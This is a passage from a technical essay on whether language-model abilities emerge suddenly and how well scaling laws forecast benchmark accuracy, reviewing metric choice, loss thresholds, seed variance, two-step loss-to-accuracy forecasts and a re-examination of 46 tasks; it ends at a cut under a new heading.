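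That 92% is weak evidence on its own, because if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics, most emergent tasks would too, whatever caused the jumps. Stronger evidence is that BIG-Bench often scores one task with several metrics, and the jumps rarely appeared under the others. Chance may also explain some cases. The paper counts at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families. That makes around 90,000 combinations (the paper's figure of a million seems to be a slip), enough for a few curves to jump by luck.

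Because LaMDA's answers were available, the team could rescore them on tasks where its multiple-choice accuracy had jumped. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives the options and the ideal ones, 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. Lower scores are better. The jumps disappeared when the team used this score instead of accuracy.

Finally, the researchers set out to produce emergence in small image-processing networks, where nobody had reported it. They trained autoencoders, which squeeze an image through a narrow layer and rebuild it, and found that the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images rebuilt with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar jumps with networks that recognize handwritten characters or digits by giving credit only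 when a network classified every image in a set correctly. A sharp enough metric can evidently make smooth progress look like a jump, but these experiments don't establish that a metric caused any particular jump in a language model.

The paper says that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages and that language models may still have real ones. Schaeffer made a stronger claim in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The evidence better supports the paper's more cautious claim.

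### A threshold in pretraining loss

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the Stanford work had not fully dispelled emergence. Wei's paper already contained some of the contrary evidence. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA's loss on the correct answers improved even while its scores stayed near chance, which is consistent with the metric argument. On the three tasks with written answers, however, the loss also began to improve faster at the point where the score rose sharply. Exact-match scoring can't cause that change in the loss, though it can exaggerate the corresponding change in the score.

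Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps in ability by plotting test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size or compute. They trained models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, and one with 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion, all using mixed English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a copy of each model and tested it on 12 sets of questions. They also did 28 smaller training runs from scratch, using models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 500 billion tokens.

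At a given loss, models of different sizes had about the same score. When scores were plotted against compute instead, the three main models mostly fell on separate curves, so loss predicted scores better than compute did. On eight of the 12 sets, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores began to improve only once the loss fell below about 2.2 nats. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of grade-school maths problems. The 28 smaller runs never scored clearly above chance on any of the four.

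Du and colleagues then tested whether the metric caused the sudden improvement. On MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with the average probability the models gave to the correct option, which changes continuously. This probability stayed at chance until the same threshold and then rose.

The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du's team argues that this wasn't progress on the task. A model that ignores every question and always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 0 when A is right. When another option is right, it scores 2, because it is off by 1 on A and by 1 on the right answer. With four options that are right equally often, its average is 1.5. A model that ignores the questions but gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. So the score can improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the experiments, the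 Brier score fell below 0.75 only once the loss had passed the threshold.

A comparison with uniform guessing weakens Schaeffer's result for LaMDA. Du's team calculated the score for uniform guessing on the four tasks in that analysis, assuming that Schaeffer's team had divided each Brier score by the number of options, as the low values suggest. Only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing. The smooth improvement in Brier score may therefore show smaller models becoming less confident in their guesses before any of them learned to answer the questions. Wei's data also suggest this. On three multiple-choice tasks, LaMDA's loss on right and wrong options fell together at first and separated only at a larger scale, when accuracy rose.

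Du and colleagues suggest that the four late tasks are simply harder. Another possible explanation is that a model must learn to answer in the multiple-choice format before its knowledge shows in its scores. The reading-comprehension results are evidence against this, since those questions have nearly the same format as MMLU and models improved on them from the start. The explanation also doesn't cover the maths problems, which aren't multiple-choice.

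In Du's results, scores stayed flat until the loss fell below 2.2 and then rose gradually, which supports a threshold but not a sudden jump. Forecasters can extend the trend once scores start rising. Before that, accuracy and the probability of the correct option are useless for forecasting, and the Brier score is misleading.

Du's team warns that the loss value of 2.2 applies only to models trained and measured in the same way. For example, the corrected Chinchilla law gives DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter model in the Chinchilla family a loss of about 2.15, which is below 2.2, but that model scored no better than guessing on MMLU.

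### The same model from many random seeds

Nearly all of these curves have one training run at each size. A run's results depend partly on chance, because the network's weights start at random values and the training text arrives in a random order. Researchers control both with a number called a seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when only the seed changes.

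The researchers first trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, so that a model had to learn a method that works at any length. They trained 200 copies at each size. At many sizes, some copies added long numbers well, others failed badly, and few scored in between. Larger models were more likely to do well.

To see how this affects a scaling curve, suppose that successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the share of runs that succeed is 30%, 45%, 55% and 70% at four increasing model sizes.

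| Model size | Successful runs | Most common result | Average over runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 30% | 5% | 31% |
| Second | 45% | 5% | 43% |
| Third | 55% | 90% | 52% |
| Largest | 70% | 90% | 65% |

A researcher who trains one model at each of four sizes will most likely see scores of 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%, and report a jump between the second and third sizes. Another researcher using different seeds might see the jump earlier or later. The average over many seeds rises smoothly, but individual models score either low or high, and none scores near 52% even when that is the average. Zhao's team saw this in the addition task, where the most common score jumped at a certain size while the average rose much more steadily.

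Averaging scores across models doesn't always remove sudden jumps. The team also trained small models to turn statements into questions, which they could do by following English grammar or by simply moving the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. When the researchers raised the share of sentences that favour the grammatical rule to 10%, the average score jumped from near zero to 80%. At that share, some models still scored near zero, while others scored between 80% and 100%.

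On a counting task, the average score fell and then recovered as the researchers made the networks wider, although successful runs kept getting better throughout. The dip came entirely from a change in how many runs succeeded. Someone who saw only the average would have concluded that larger models were worse at counting.

For addition, Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes continuously with the model's probabilities. The runs still split into two groups, so exact-match scoring did not cause the split. There was also a real threshold at three layers. No model with fewer layers learned to add the longer numbers, and the successful group appeared abruptly at three. Most runs began to succeed only at larger sizes, so a study with one run per size would have overestimated how large a model needs to be.

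Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the team used two existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values 80 times and trained each copy further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mix, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero, which is worse than guessing, because they didn't produce a valid option. With 10% MMLU, some copies scored near zero and the others scored 25% or higher. With more than 20% MMLU, all copies scored about 25% or higher. The larger model had no failures with 10% MMLU. The smaller model's loss on the MMLU questions also split into two groups, but its ordinary training loss formed a single smooth cluster.

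These results are weaker evidence about large models than the addition results are about small ones. The experiment reset the top of a trained network instead of training one from scratch, and much of the difference between the groups came from whether a copy had relearned the answer format, not how much it knew. Du's findings also suggest that luck affects MMLU scores less in full pretraining. If it mattered as much there, models with equal loss should have had widely scattered scores, but Du's points fell close to one curve. This comparison isn't decisive, because there were only about 30 runs and most were still at chance on MMLU.

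### From a smooth metric to the score users want

Schaeffer's team showed that a jump in exact match is poor evidence of a sudden change in the model. Their explanation is very likely right for GPT-3's arithmetic, but it doesn't apply to every task. Du's threshold and Zhao's two groups both remain when the metric changes, though neither result supports the idea that an ability appears at one fixed size. As of October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

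None of this work tested a forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues call the curves under their preferred metrics predictable, but they already had the large models' scores when they drew those curves. They did not fit a formula to small models, extend it to a larger one and report the error, so there is no extrapolation factor to compare with the forecasts for GPT-4 or BIG-Bench. A smooth curve is easier to extend than a flat one, but this work does not show how far anyone can extend it.

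Someone who forecasts a smooth metric must still convert it into the score people want, and the conversion magnifies small errors. If forecast accuracy per token is 0.95, give or take 0.01, the exact-match score for a 20-token answer could be anywhere between 29% and 44%. For a 100-token answer, raising accuracy per token from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the exact-match score from 13% to 37%.

The conversion from token accuracy to exact-match score also depends on how errors cluster. A model that gets 80% of tokens right, with independent errors, completes about 1% of 20-token answers correctly. Another model might get every token right on three quarters of the questions and only 20% of tokens right on the rest. Its token accuracy is also 80%, but its exact-match score is 75%. The smaller models in a family may not show which pattern the large one will have.

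Exact match is the right metric for a user who needs correct sums, because a sum with one wrong digit is useless to them, but it is a bad metric for seeing progress. Edit distance can show a developer that small models are getting closer to correct sums. To predict when the sums will be right often enough to rely on, the developer also has to know how edit distance will relate to exact match in a model that nobody has trained yet.

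## Predicting task accuracy in two steps, through loss

In two-step prediction, forecasters predict a large model's loss from its size and training data, then use a second fitted curve to convert that loss into accuracy, the score users want. Finnveden and Owen had applied this method to other people's published results. By 2024, several teams were training small models specifically to make these predictions.

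### The loss law and the link to accuracy

The loss law usually has the Chinchilla form, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, with constants fitted to the forecaster's own small runs. L can be the loss on general text or the task loss, which is the model's loss on the correct answers to the test questions.

Researchers have mostly used two shapes for the link from loss to accuracy. One is an exponential:

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL)

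Here ε is roughly the error rate of a model that only guesses, and k and γ are fitted constants. The model's lead over guessing is k × e^(−γL), so each equal drop in loss multiplies that lead by the same factor. Nothing in the formula slows the improvement as the model approaches a perfect score. The other shape is a sigmoid, which flattens at both ends:

accuracy = c − a/(1 + e^(−s(L − L₀)))

At high loss the accuracy is c − a, close to chance, and at low loss it approaches c, which is usually about 100%. L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the rise, and s sets how steep the rise is.

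Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) published their fitted constants in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, so we can work through one of their forecasts. They predicted the MMLU accuracy of a model with 13.2 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. They measured task loss per byte of text instead of per token, which makes it depend less on the tokenizer.

L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 = 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.72

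accuracy = 1.00 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83 × (0.72 − 0.62))) = 54%

The model actually scored about 51.5%. The team's forecast, made with unrounded constants, missed by 0.3 points, so rounding the constants to two decimals shifts the forecast by two or three points. Where the curves linking loss to accuracy are steepest, an error of 0.01 in the loss changes the forecast by 0.9 points on MMLU and 2.3 points on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a scene.

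Splitting the forecast lets researchers fit the link between loss and accuracy to data that the loss law can't use. Any model with a known loss and score gives a point on the curve, even a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training). Bhagia and colleagues had only 16 finished small models for the loss law but about 1,400 checkpoints for the link. When they merged the two steps into one formula with seven constants and fitted it to the finished models alone, the average error was over 30 points, and on one task the fitted formula ignored model size. Their formula is only one way to predict accuracy in a single step, and Krajewski and colleagues have since argued that a simpler direct law works better than two steps.

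Neither the exponential nor the sigmoid link is always better. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolated the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, along its own training run. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the exponential was typically off by 13 points and the sigmoid by 7. On the easier set, ARC-Easy, the exponential was off by 0.1 points and the sigmoid by 3.6. A forecaster who has only the early part of the curve may not be able to tell which shape the rest will follow.

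### Over-trained models and an average of 17 tasks

The Chinchilla law comes from models trained near the compute-optimal balance, but many developers over-train their models. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) tested whether a law fitted mostly to balanced runs still works for over-trained ones. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three public text collections. The number of tokens per parameter, M, ranged from 5 to 640, which is 32 times the usual 20.

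Their loss law is the Chinchilla law written in terms of compute and M. Since C = 6ND and M = D/N, the model size is N = √(C/(6M)) and the number of tokens is D = √(CM/6). If α and β are equal, putting these into the law gives:

L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

The exponent η is half of α. As M rises, the a term grows because the model is getting too small, and the b term shrinks because the model has more text. M appears only inside the brackets, so over-training raises the avoidable loss by a fixed percentage and doesn't change how fast that loss falls with compute. Gadre and colleagues saw this in their runs, where the curves for different values of M were nearly parallel lines on logarithmic axes.

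Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, with η at about 0.178 and the optimum at 20 tokens per parameter, an over-trained run at 640 tokens per parameter has about 20% more avoidable loss than a balanced run with the same compute. Its model is 5.7 times smaller. The over-trained run needs about 2.7 times the compute to match the balanced run's loss, and its model is then still 3.4 times smaller.

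Gadre's team fitted the loss law to just five small runs. Four had 20 tokens per parameter and up to 411 million parameters. The fifth was the only over-trained one, an 11-million-parameter model with 320 tokens per parameter. From these, the team predicted the losses of two much larger runs:

- A model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, which is 32 times over-trained.
- A model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens, which is close to compute-optimal.

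Both predictions were within 0.7% of the measured loss. The five runs together took 2.4 × 10^19 FLOPs, about 300 times less than the over-trained target. The two targets took about 370 and 280 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. These figures leave out the compute used to find good settings for the small models, for which the team first trained 435 others.

An error of 0.7% is impressive for a loss forecast but may be too large for a task forecast. On a loss of 2.5 nats, it is almost 0.02 nats, and by the corrected Chinchilla law, the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only about 0.03 nats. Runs with 5 tokens per parameter also did not follow the trend of the law that gave the 0.7% error, and that law often predicted loss on computer code badly for models trained on filtered English text.

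For tasks, the team used the exponential link to predict the average error rate over 17 tests. It added a balanced 1.4-billion-parameter run to the fit, which brought the compute to 2.7 × 10^20 FLOPs, about a twentieth of the smaller target's. The extrapolation factors for tasks were therefore only about 32 and 24.

For models trained on RedPajama, one of the three collections, the forecast of the average error rate was off by 3.6% for the over-trained model and by 0.05% for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. These errors are relative, so if the models got half the questions wrong, the forecasts would be off by 1.8 and 0.025 percentage points. The smaller error must be partly luck, since the same method was off by 2.94% for a model of the same size trained on RefinedWeb, another collection.

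Without the extra 1.4-billion-parameter run, the error for the 6.9-billion-parameter model rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. The loss law had worked without any model as large as 1.4 billion parameters, so fitting the link evidently takes more compute than fitting the loss law.

Accuracy on single tasks was much harder to predict. The table shows the relative errors for the 6.9-billion-parameter model when trained on each collection. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in OpenBookQA, it answers elementary science questions.

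| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

If a model really gets 40% of HellaSwag questions wrong, a relative error of 80% means a forecast of 8% or 72%.

The 17 tasks were also easier to forecast than a random selection would have been. Gadre's team started with 46 and kept those on which at least one of its 154-million-parameter models scored 10 points above chance. The team reports that its results for the average still held when it added tasks with scores near chance, such as MMLU. It left predictions for individual tasks to future work, and other researchers later re-examined the 46 one at a time.

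### Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta predicted the ARC-Challenge accuracy of a far larger model, its flagship, in two steps. Meta first fitted a straight line relating compute to the loss on correct answers in its compute-optimal small models. The compute axis was presumably logarithmic, since on an ordinary axis the line would soon predict a negative loss. Meta then used a sigmoid to convert that loss into accuracy.

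Training the largest of the small models took about 10^22 FLOPs, and training the 405-billion-parameter flagship took about 4 × 10^25. The loss forecast therefore spanned a roughly 4,000-fold increase in compute, which Meta rounds up to four orders of magnitude. Meta describes the forecast of the final score as quite accurate and only slightly too low.

The step from loss to accuracy required a shorter extrapolation, because Meta also fitted it to its older Llama 2 models. The largest had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOPs by the 6ND rule. The flagship used about 45 times as much compute. The longer extrapolation was in the loss, where scaling laws are most reliable, and the fit for accuracy included models that were already good at the task.

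This is a sensible way to use old models, but it assumes that a given loss on the correct answers corresponds to the same accuracy in both generations, even though Llama 2 had a different mix of training text and a different tokenizer. Meta reported the result for only one benchmark, and that doesn't show how well the method would have worked on others.

### A ladder of 16 small models

A scaling ladder is a series of models trained by one recipe at increasing compute. Bhagia and colleagues built one to forecast accuracy on individual tasks for OLMo 2, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the compute-optimal number of tokens. The two target models were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion.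 The 16 ladder runs together used 5.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, just under 1% of the targets' combined compute. The smaller target used about 80 times as much compute as the largest ladder run, and the larger target used about 200 times as much.

Both targets were heavily over-trained. The smaller one had 573 tokens per parameter, while no ladder model had more than 200. The team therefore predicted loss from N and D separately, because a large model trained briefly and a small one trained for a long time can use the same compute but have different losses.

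They tested eight multiple-choice tasks in a format called ranked classification. The model never sees a list of options. It computes the loss of each option's text as an answer to the question, and the option with the lowest loss counts as the model's choice. The results varied a lot by task:

| Task | Questions | Error in forecast loss (7B) | Error in accuracy, points (7B) | Error in accuracy, points (13B) |
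|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 1.3% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 2.0% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 4.3% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.3% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 11.7% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 1.3% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 13.3% | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 7.0% | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The forecasts were within about 2 points for both models on the first four tasks, but the average error on the other four was 6.9 points. The team had left out two more tasks, BoolQ and WinoGrande, because their results were noisier.

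When the team fitted a smaller ladder, using 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter target's compute, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Including larger models in the ladder helped more than training small ones for longer. The full ladder worked fairly well for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with about 590 times the compute of the largest ladder run. Its forecasts stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, though errors were larger overall.

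However, most people give MMLU to a language model by listing the options and asking for a letter, rather than by ranked classification. Small models can only guess in that format, so the ladder couldn't forecast scores for it. The team did predict those scores to within 0.4 points, but only by fitting the link between loss and accuracy to checkpoints of the target models, from as late as halfway through training for the smaller target and a quarter of the way for the larger. By then the developer has already spent much of the money for training, and the forecast comes too late to save it.

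### Four tasks that went wrong

Bhagia and colleagues mainly blame noise. They measured how much the largest ladder model's loss on each task varied across its last ten checkpoints. Across ten tasks, including the two they had left out, this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in the step from loss to accuracy. Developers can measure this noise before training the large model, so it could show them which forecasts to distrust.

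That correlation depends heavily on a single task, though, WinoGrande, which had by far the noisiest loss and by far the largest error in the link. Without it, the correlation in the team's published figures falls to about 0.33. Noise is also a poor explanation for ARC-Challenge, which had the worst forecast even though its loss was less noisy than the average for the ten tasks.

The predictions for the four tasks failed in different ways. For CommonsenseQA, the link from loss to accuracy was off by only 1% when the team gave it the true loss, but the forecast of the loss was far too low. This had a limited effect on the predicted accuracy because accuracy on this task changes slowly with loss. For OpenBookQA, the loss forecast was accurate but the link was off by 8%. This test has only 500 questions, so chance alone typically moves a score near 50% by about 2 points.

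On the two ARC tests, both steps made the predicted accuracy too low. The forecast loss was too high, and the link from loss to accuracy gave too low an accuracy even for the true loss. The forecasts were off by more than 10 points, which the test size can't explain, since chance would typically move an ARC-Challenge score by about 1.4 points. The fitted constants suggest a possible reason. The loss from limited model size falls as 1/N^0.23 in the MMLU law but as 1/N^0.79 in the ARC-Challenge law, where N is the number of parameters. According to the ARC-Challenge fit, growing a model beyond 1.3 billion parameters barely reduces the loss, and the remaining floor is high. If fitting to small models set that floor too high, forecasts for every larger model would be too pessimistic.

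The ARC forecasts were much more accurate when the team used the models' loss on ordinary web text instead of task loss. The ARC-Challenge errors fell from 10.4 and 11.1 points to 0.9 and 2.5, and the ARC-Easy errors fell almost as much. The HellaSwag forecasts got worse, with errors of 3.7 and 4.7 points, but the average error over all eight tasks fell from about 4 points to under 3.

Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss as the default, because web text may happen to resemble these particular tests and because task loss did better on the two tests with the most questions. Their recommendation is reasonable, but nobody could have known in advance which loss to use for ARC. Choosing the better loss for each task after seeing the results would make the method look more accurate than it is.

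### What the right answer's loss leaves out

Task loss ignores the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues blame these probabilities for much of the trouble with multiple-choice forecasts. If they rise, they can cancel out the gain in accuracy from even a large improvement in task loss.

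Suppose a question has four options, and a smaller and a larger model give them these probabilities. Some probability goes to text that isn't one of the options.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Most tempting wrong answer | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Other two wrong answers | 0.10 and 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.02 |
| Text that is not an option | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Loss on the right answer (nats) | 1.61 | 0.92 |
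| Right answer's share among the options | 40% | 43% |
| Result | Correct | Wrong |

The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability, yet gets the question wrong. It is better at identifying plausible answers, which raises the probability of a tempting wrong answer even more than that of the right one. A forecast based on the loss alone would wrongly predict higher accuracy on this question.

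The Brier score doesn't solve the problem either. Calculated from the shares among the four options, it worsens here from 0.50 to 0.56, because it also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

Schaeffer and Schoelkopf's team measured the effect on five open model families and 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between models' scores and their training compute at each stage of the scoring. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the team divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Switching to the Brier score changed little, and switching to accuracy weakened the correlations further. The correlations weakened in the same order for most of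 the other benchmarks and model families.

Predictions become less precise as soon as the calculation includes the wrong options. The model gets a question right whenever the right answer has more than half of the options' total probability. A share below half is a poor guide to whether the model gets the question right. If the right answer has 40%, the model is right when the other 60% is spread evenly over three wrong options and wrong when one of them has more than 40%.

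The paper argues that these fluctuations don't cancel out, even over a large test. Moving probability from one wrong option to another may change nothing or flip the answer, depending on how close each option's probability was to that of the right one, so there is no reason for the effects to balance.

This argument is right about single questions but doesn't rule out a stable curve for a whole test. Bhagia's MMLU forecasts used only the loss on correct answers and were within 1 point. The wrong answers mattered just as much on those questions, but their combined effect seems to have changed with loss in the large models much as it had in the small ones. The link from loss to accuracy assumes this, and it fails if, beyond the scale of the small models, wrong answers become more or less probable at a given loss.

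One possible remedy is to forecast the wrong answers too. The team found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, so there may be a trend to fit. But for the same probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. A useful forecast would also need a separate trend for every option of every question, because an average over the test doesn't show which answers will change between right and wrong. The paper leaves open whether anyone can do this.

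Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler version that gives each test one loss covering both right and wrong options. On average, this loss tracked accuracy more closely, as expected if wrong answers were the missing information. But the overall forecasts got worse, and the error on MMLU rose from under 1 point to about 10. The new loss varied so little between models that tiny errors in predicting it became large errors in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, for example, which has two options per question, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and a loss of 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%.

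### Whether equal loss means equal ability

A curve that predicts accuracy from loss makes sense only if models with the same loss have about the same ability. Du and colleagues found this for models of different sizes trained on the same text. It is less obvious that this holds when the training text, network design or training method changes.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out which of these changes matter. For each training setup, they plotted loss on general text against loss on the correct answers to test questions. The points followed a curve of this form:

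test loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the setup could reach on the text and on the test, and K and κ are fitted constants. The team then changed one part of the setup at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the same curve.

Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents moved it slightly. Model size, context length and optimizer settings made almost no difference. Changing the tokenizer had only a small effect, as did replacing the transformer with Mamba, a network that processes text very differently.

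The published results for individual models show the contrast. All three models below have about 420 million parameters and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens. Text loss is averaged over five collections, and test loss over five tasks.

| Model | Training text | Text loss | Test loss | MMLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
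| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on text, but the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection filtered for educational value, has a much lower loss on test answers. However, the Llama trained on C4 has a slightly lower loss on HellaSwag and PIQA, which are about everyday situations. The two models trained on C4 have similar losses on both text and test answers, despite their different designs.

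The small models should therefore use the same training data as the large one. Bhagia's ladder met this condition, and Gadre and colleagues also fitted each forecast to models trained on a single collection of data. Meta's use of Llama 2 was riskier, but less so than the table suggests, because Meta predicted accuracy from the loss on the correct answers, which already includes much of the effect of the training data.

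The comparison covers only part of the chain, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on test answers rather than accuracy. Their curve fitted loss on ARC-Challenge well for Mamba models whose accuracy never rose above chance. Models from two setups could have the same loss and still give different probabilities to the wrong answers. The team also found one set of models, trained by others, that fell off the expected curve, possibly because they used the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to predict them.

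Direct counterexamples come from Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They trained models on artificial text from sources whose probabilities they knew exactly, so they could tell when a model's loss was as low as possible. They then compared models that had all reached nearly the same loss, and found three ways to make the models differ on tasks:

- **Longer training.** Accuracy on tasks kept improving after the loss had stopped falling.
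- **Larger models.** At the same loss, larger models gained 2.0 to 6.9 points, depending on the type of text.
- **A different training method.** The team trained one model with an added objective meant to spoil its performance on tasks. Its loss was 3.206, against 3.204 for a normal model of the same size, but its accuracy was 83.1% instead of 89.9% on one task and 42.3% instead of 49.2% on another.

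Liu and colleagues explain this by the flatness of the solution that training finds. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that ordinary training keeps moving towards flatter solutions after the loss has reached its minimum. In their experiments, models with flatter solutions did better on tasks. A larger network has more possible solutions, including flatter ones.

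These results show that loss doesn't determine everything a model can do, but they are only weak evidence against two-step forecasts. Most of the models filled in masked words instead of predicting the next token, and real language models are far from the lowest possible loss. More importantly, Liu's team tested its models by training a new classifier on their internal representations or by fine-tuning the whole network. Two models at the minimum loss give the same probabilities to the same text, so a test that only compares those probabilities, as ranked classification does, could show little difference between them on text like their training data. The differences Liu's team found would matter more to a developer who plans to train the model further before release.

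## How many tasks scale predictably: a re-examination of 46

Gadre and colleagues tested their models on 46 tasks, but they forecast in detail only an average over 17 of them. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the published results for all 46 to see how many individual tasks follow a scaling law. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 tasks, or 39%.

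### Sorting the tasks

For each task, the team plotted the models' accuracy against their loss on held-out text and put the plot into one of six groups. The scores in this table are made-up examples for five models, ordered from highest loss to lowest.

| Group | Accuracy as loss falls | Example scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Rises, staying close to the trend | 30, 36, 43, 49, 56 |
| Noisy | Rises, but varies greatly around the trend | 30, 45, 34, 58, 50 |
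| Breakthrough | Stays flat, rises abruptly, then levels off | 25, 25, 26, 58, 60 |
| Nonmonotonic | Switches between rising and falling | 30, 38, 33, 29, 41 |
| Inverse | Falls | 45, 41, 38, 34, 30 |
| Trendless | Stays flat, or is too noisy to show a trend | 25, 27, 24, 26, 25 |

CommonsenseQA, for example, was nonmonotonic in these results.

The team sorted the plots by eye, using informal definitions so that the result wouldn't depend on one formula. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort some tasks differently, but point out that researchers might disagree about formal criteria too.

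They also fitted Gadre's exponential link between loss and accuracy to every task. If a task follows this link, plotting its accuracy against e^(−γL), the part of the formula that depends on loss, gives a straight line, which is why the paper often calls predictable scaling "linear". For each task the team reported R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the curve explains. Because of the limits the team set on the fitted constants, the curve can't go down as loss falls. On a task where models with lower loss do worse, the best fit is therefore a flat line, with an R² near zero.

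A short test can also produce a low R². Suppose the models' true accuracies are spread evenly between 25% and 32%, and the test has 200 questions. Chance typically shifts each score by about 3.2 points, which is more than the distance between most of the models' true accuracies and their average. Even a curve that passed exactly through the true accuracies would have an R² of only about 0.28. The task could easily appear to have no trend even if every model was slightly better than the one before.

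### What the 39% measures

Larger models also do better on noisy and breakthrough tasks, so more than 39% of tasks improve with scale. A breakthrough task may follow a regular curve, since its shape is roughly a sigmoid, the function Bhagia and colleagues used to predict accuracy from loss. But a forecaster who has only the flat part of the curve can't tell where the rise will come. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) treats the variety of curve shapes across tasks as a major obstacle to extrapolation, and tries a predictor that doesn't assume a particular formula.

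The figure is also imprecise. Counting five borderline tasks as predictable would raise it to 50%. Even if the 46 tasks were a random sample of all the tests people might use, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 25% to 53%. They aren't, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Many of these tasks may have been too hard for the models. The largest training run in Gadre's study took about 8 × 10^21 FLOPs, around a fortieth of GPT-3's, and most runs were far smaller. Gadre's team left 29 of the 46 tasks out of its average because its 154-million-parameter models never scored far enough above chance on them. Models that score near chance produce a flat or erratic line, which may become regular once models are large enough to solve some of the problems. Krajewski and colleagues, who trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, report that accuracy follows a simple law. Someone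 who can train only small models still can't predict from a flat line, even if it would become regular with larger ones.

The 39% figure may be too high, because Lourie's team sorted the plots with all the models' scores available and did not test whether the small models' results would have predicted those of the large models. A task can look regular in hindsight and still be hard to forecast. HellaSwag looks very regular, since models trained on C4 and on RedPajama follow the same curve, but Gadre's HellaSwag forecasts for the 6.9-billion-parameter models were far off.

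So 39% describes one set of small models on one set of tests reasonably well, but I wouldn't use it as the probability that a given forecast will work.

### The same task in two studies

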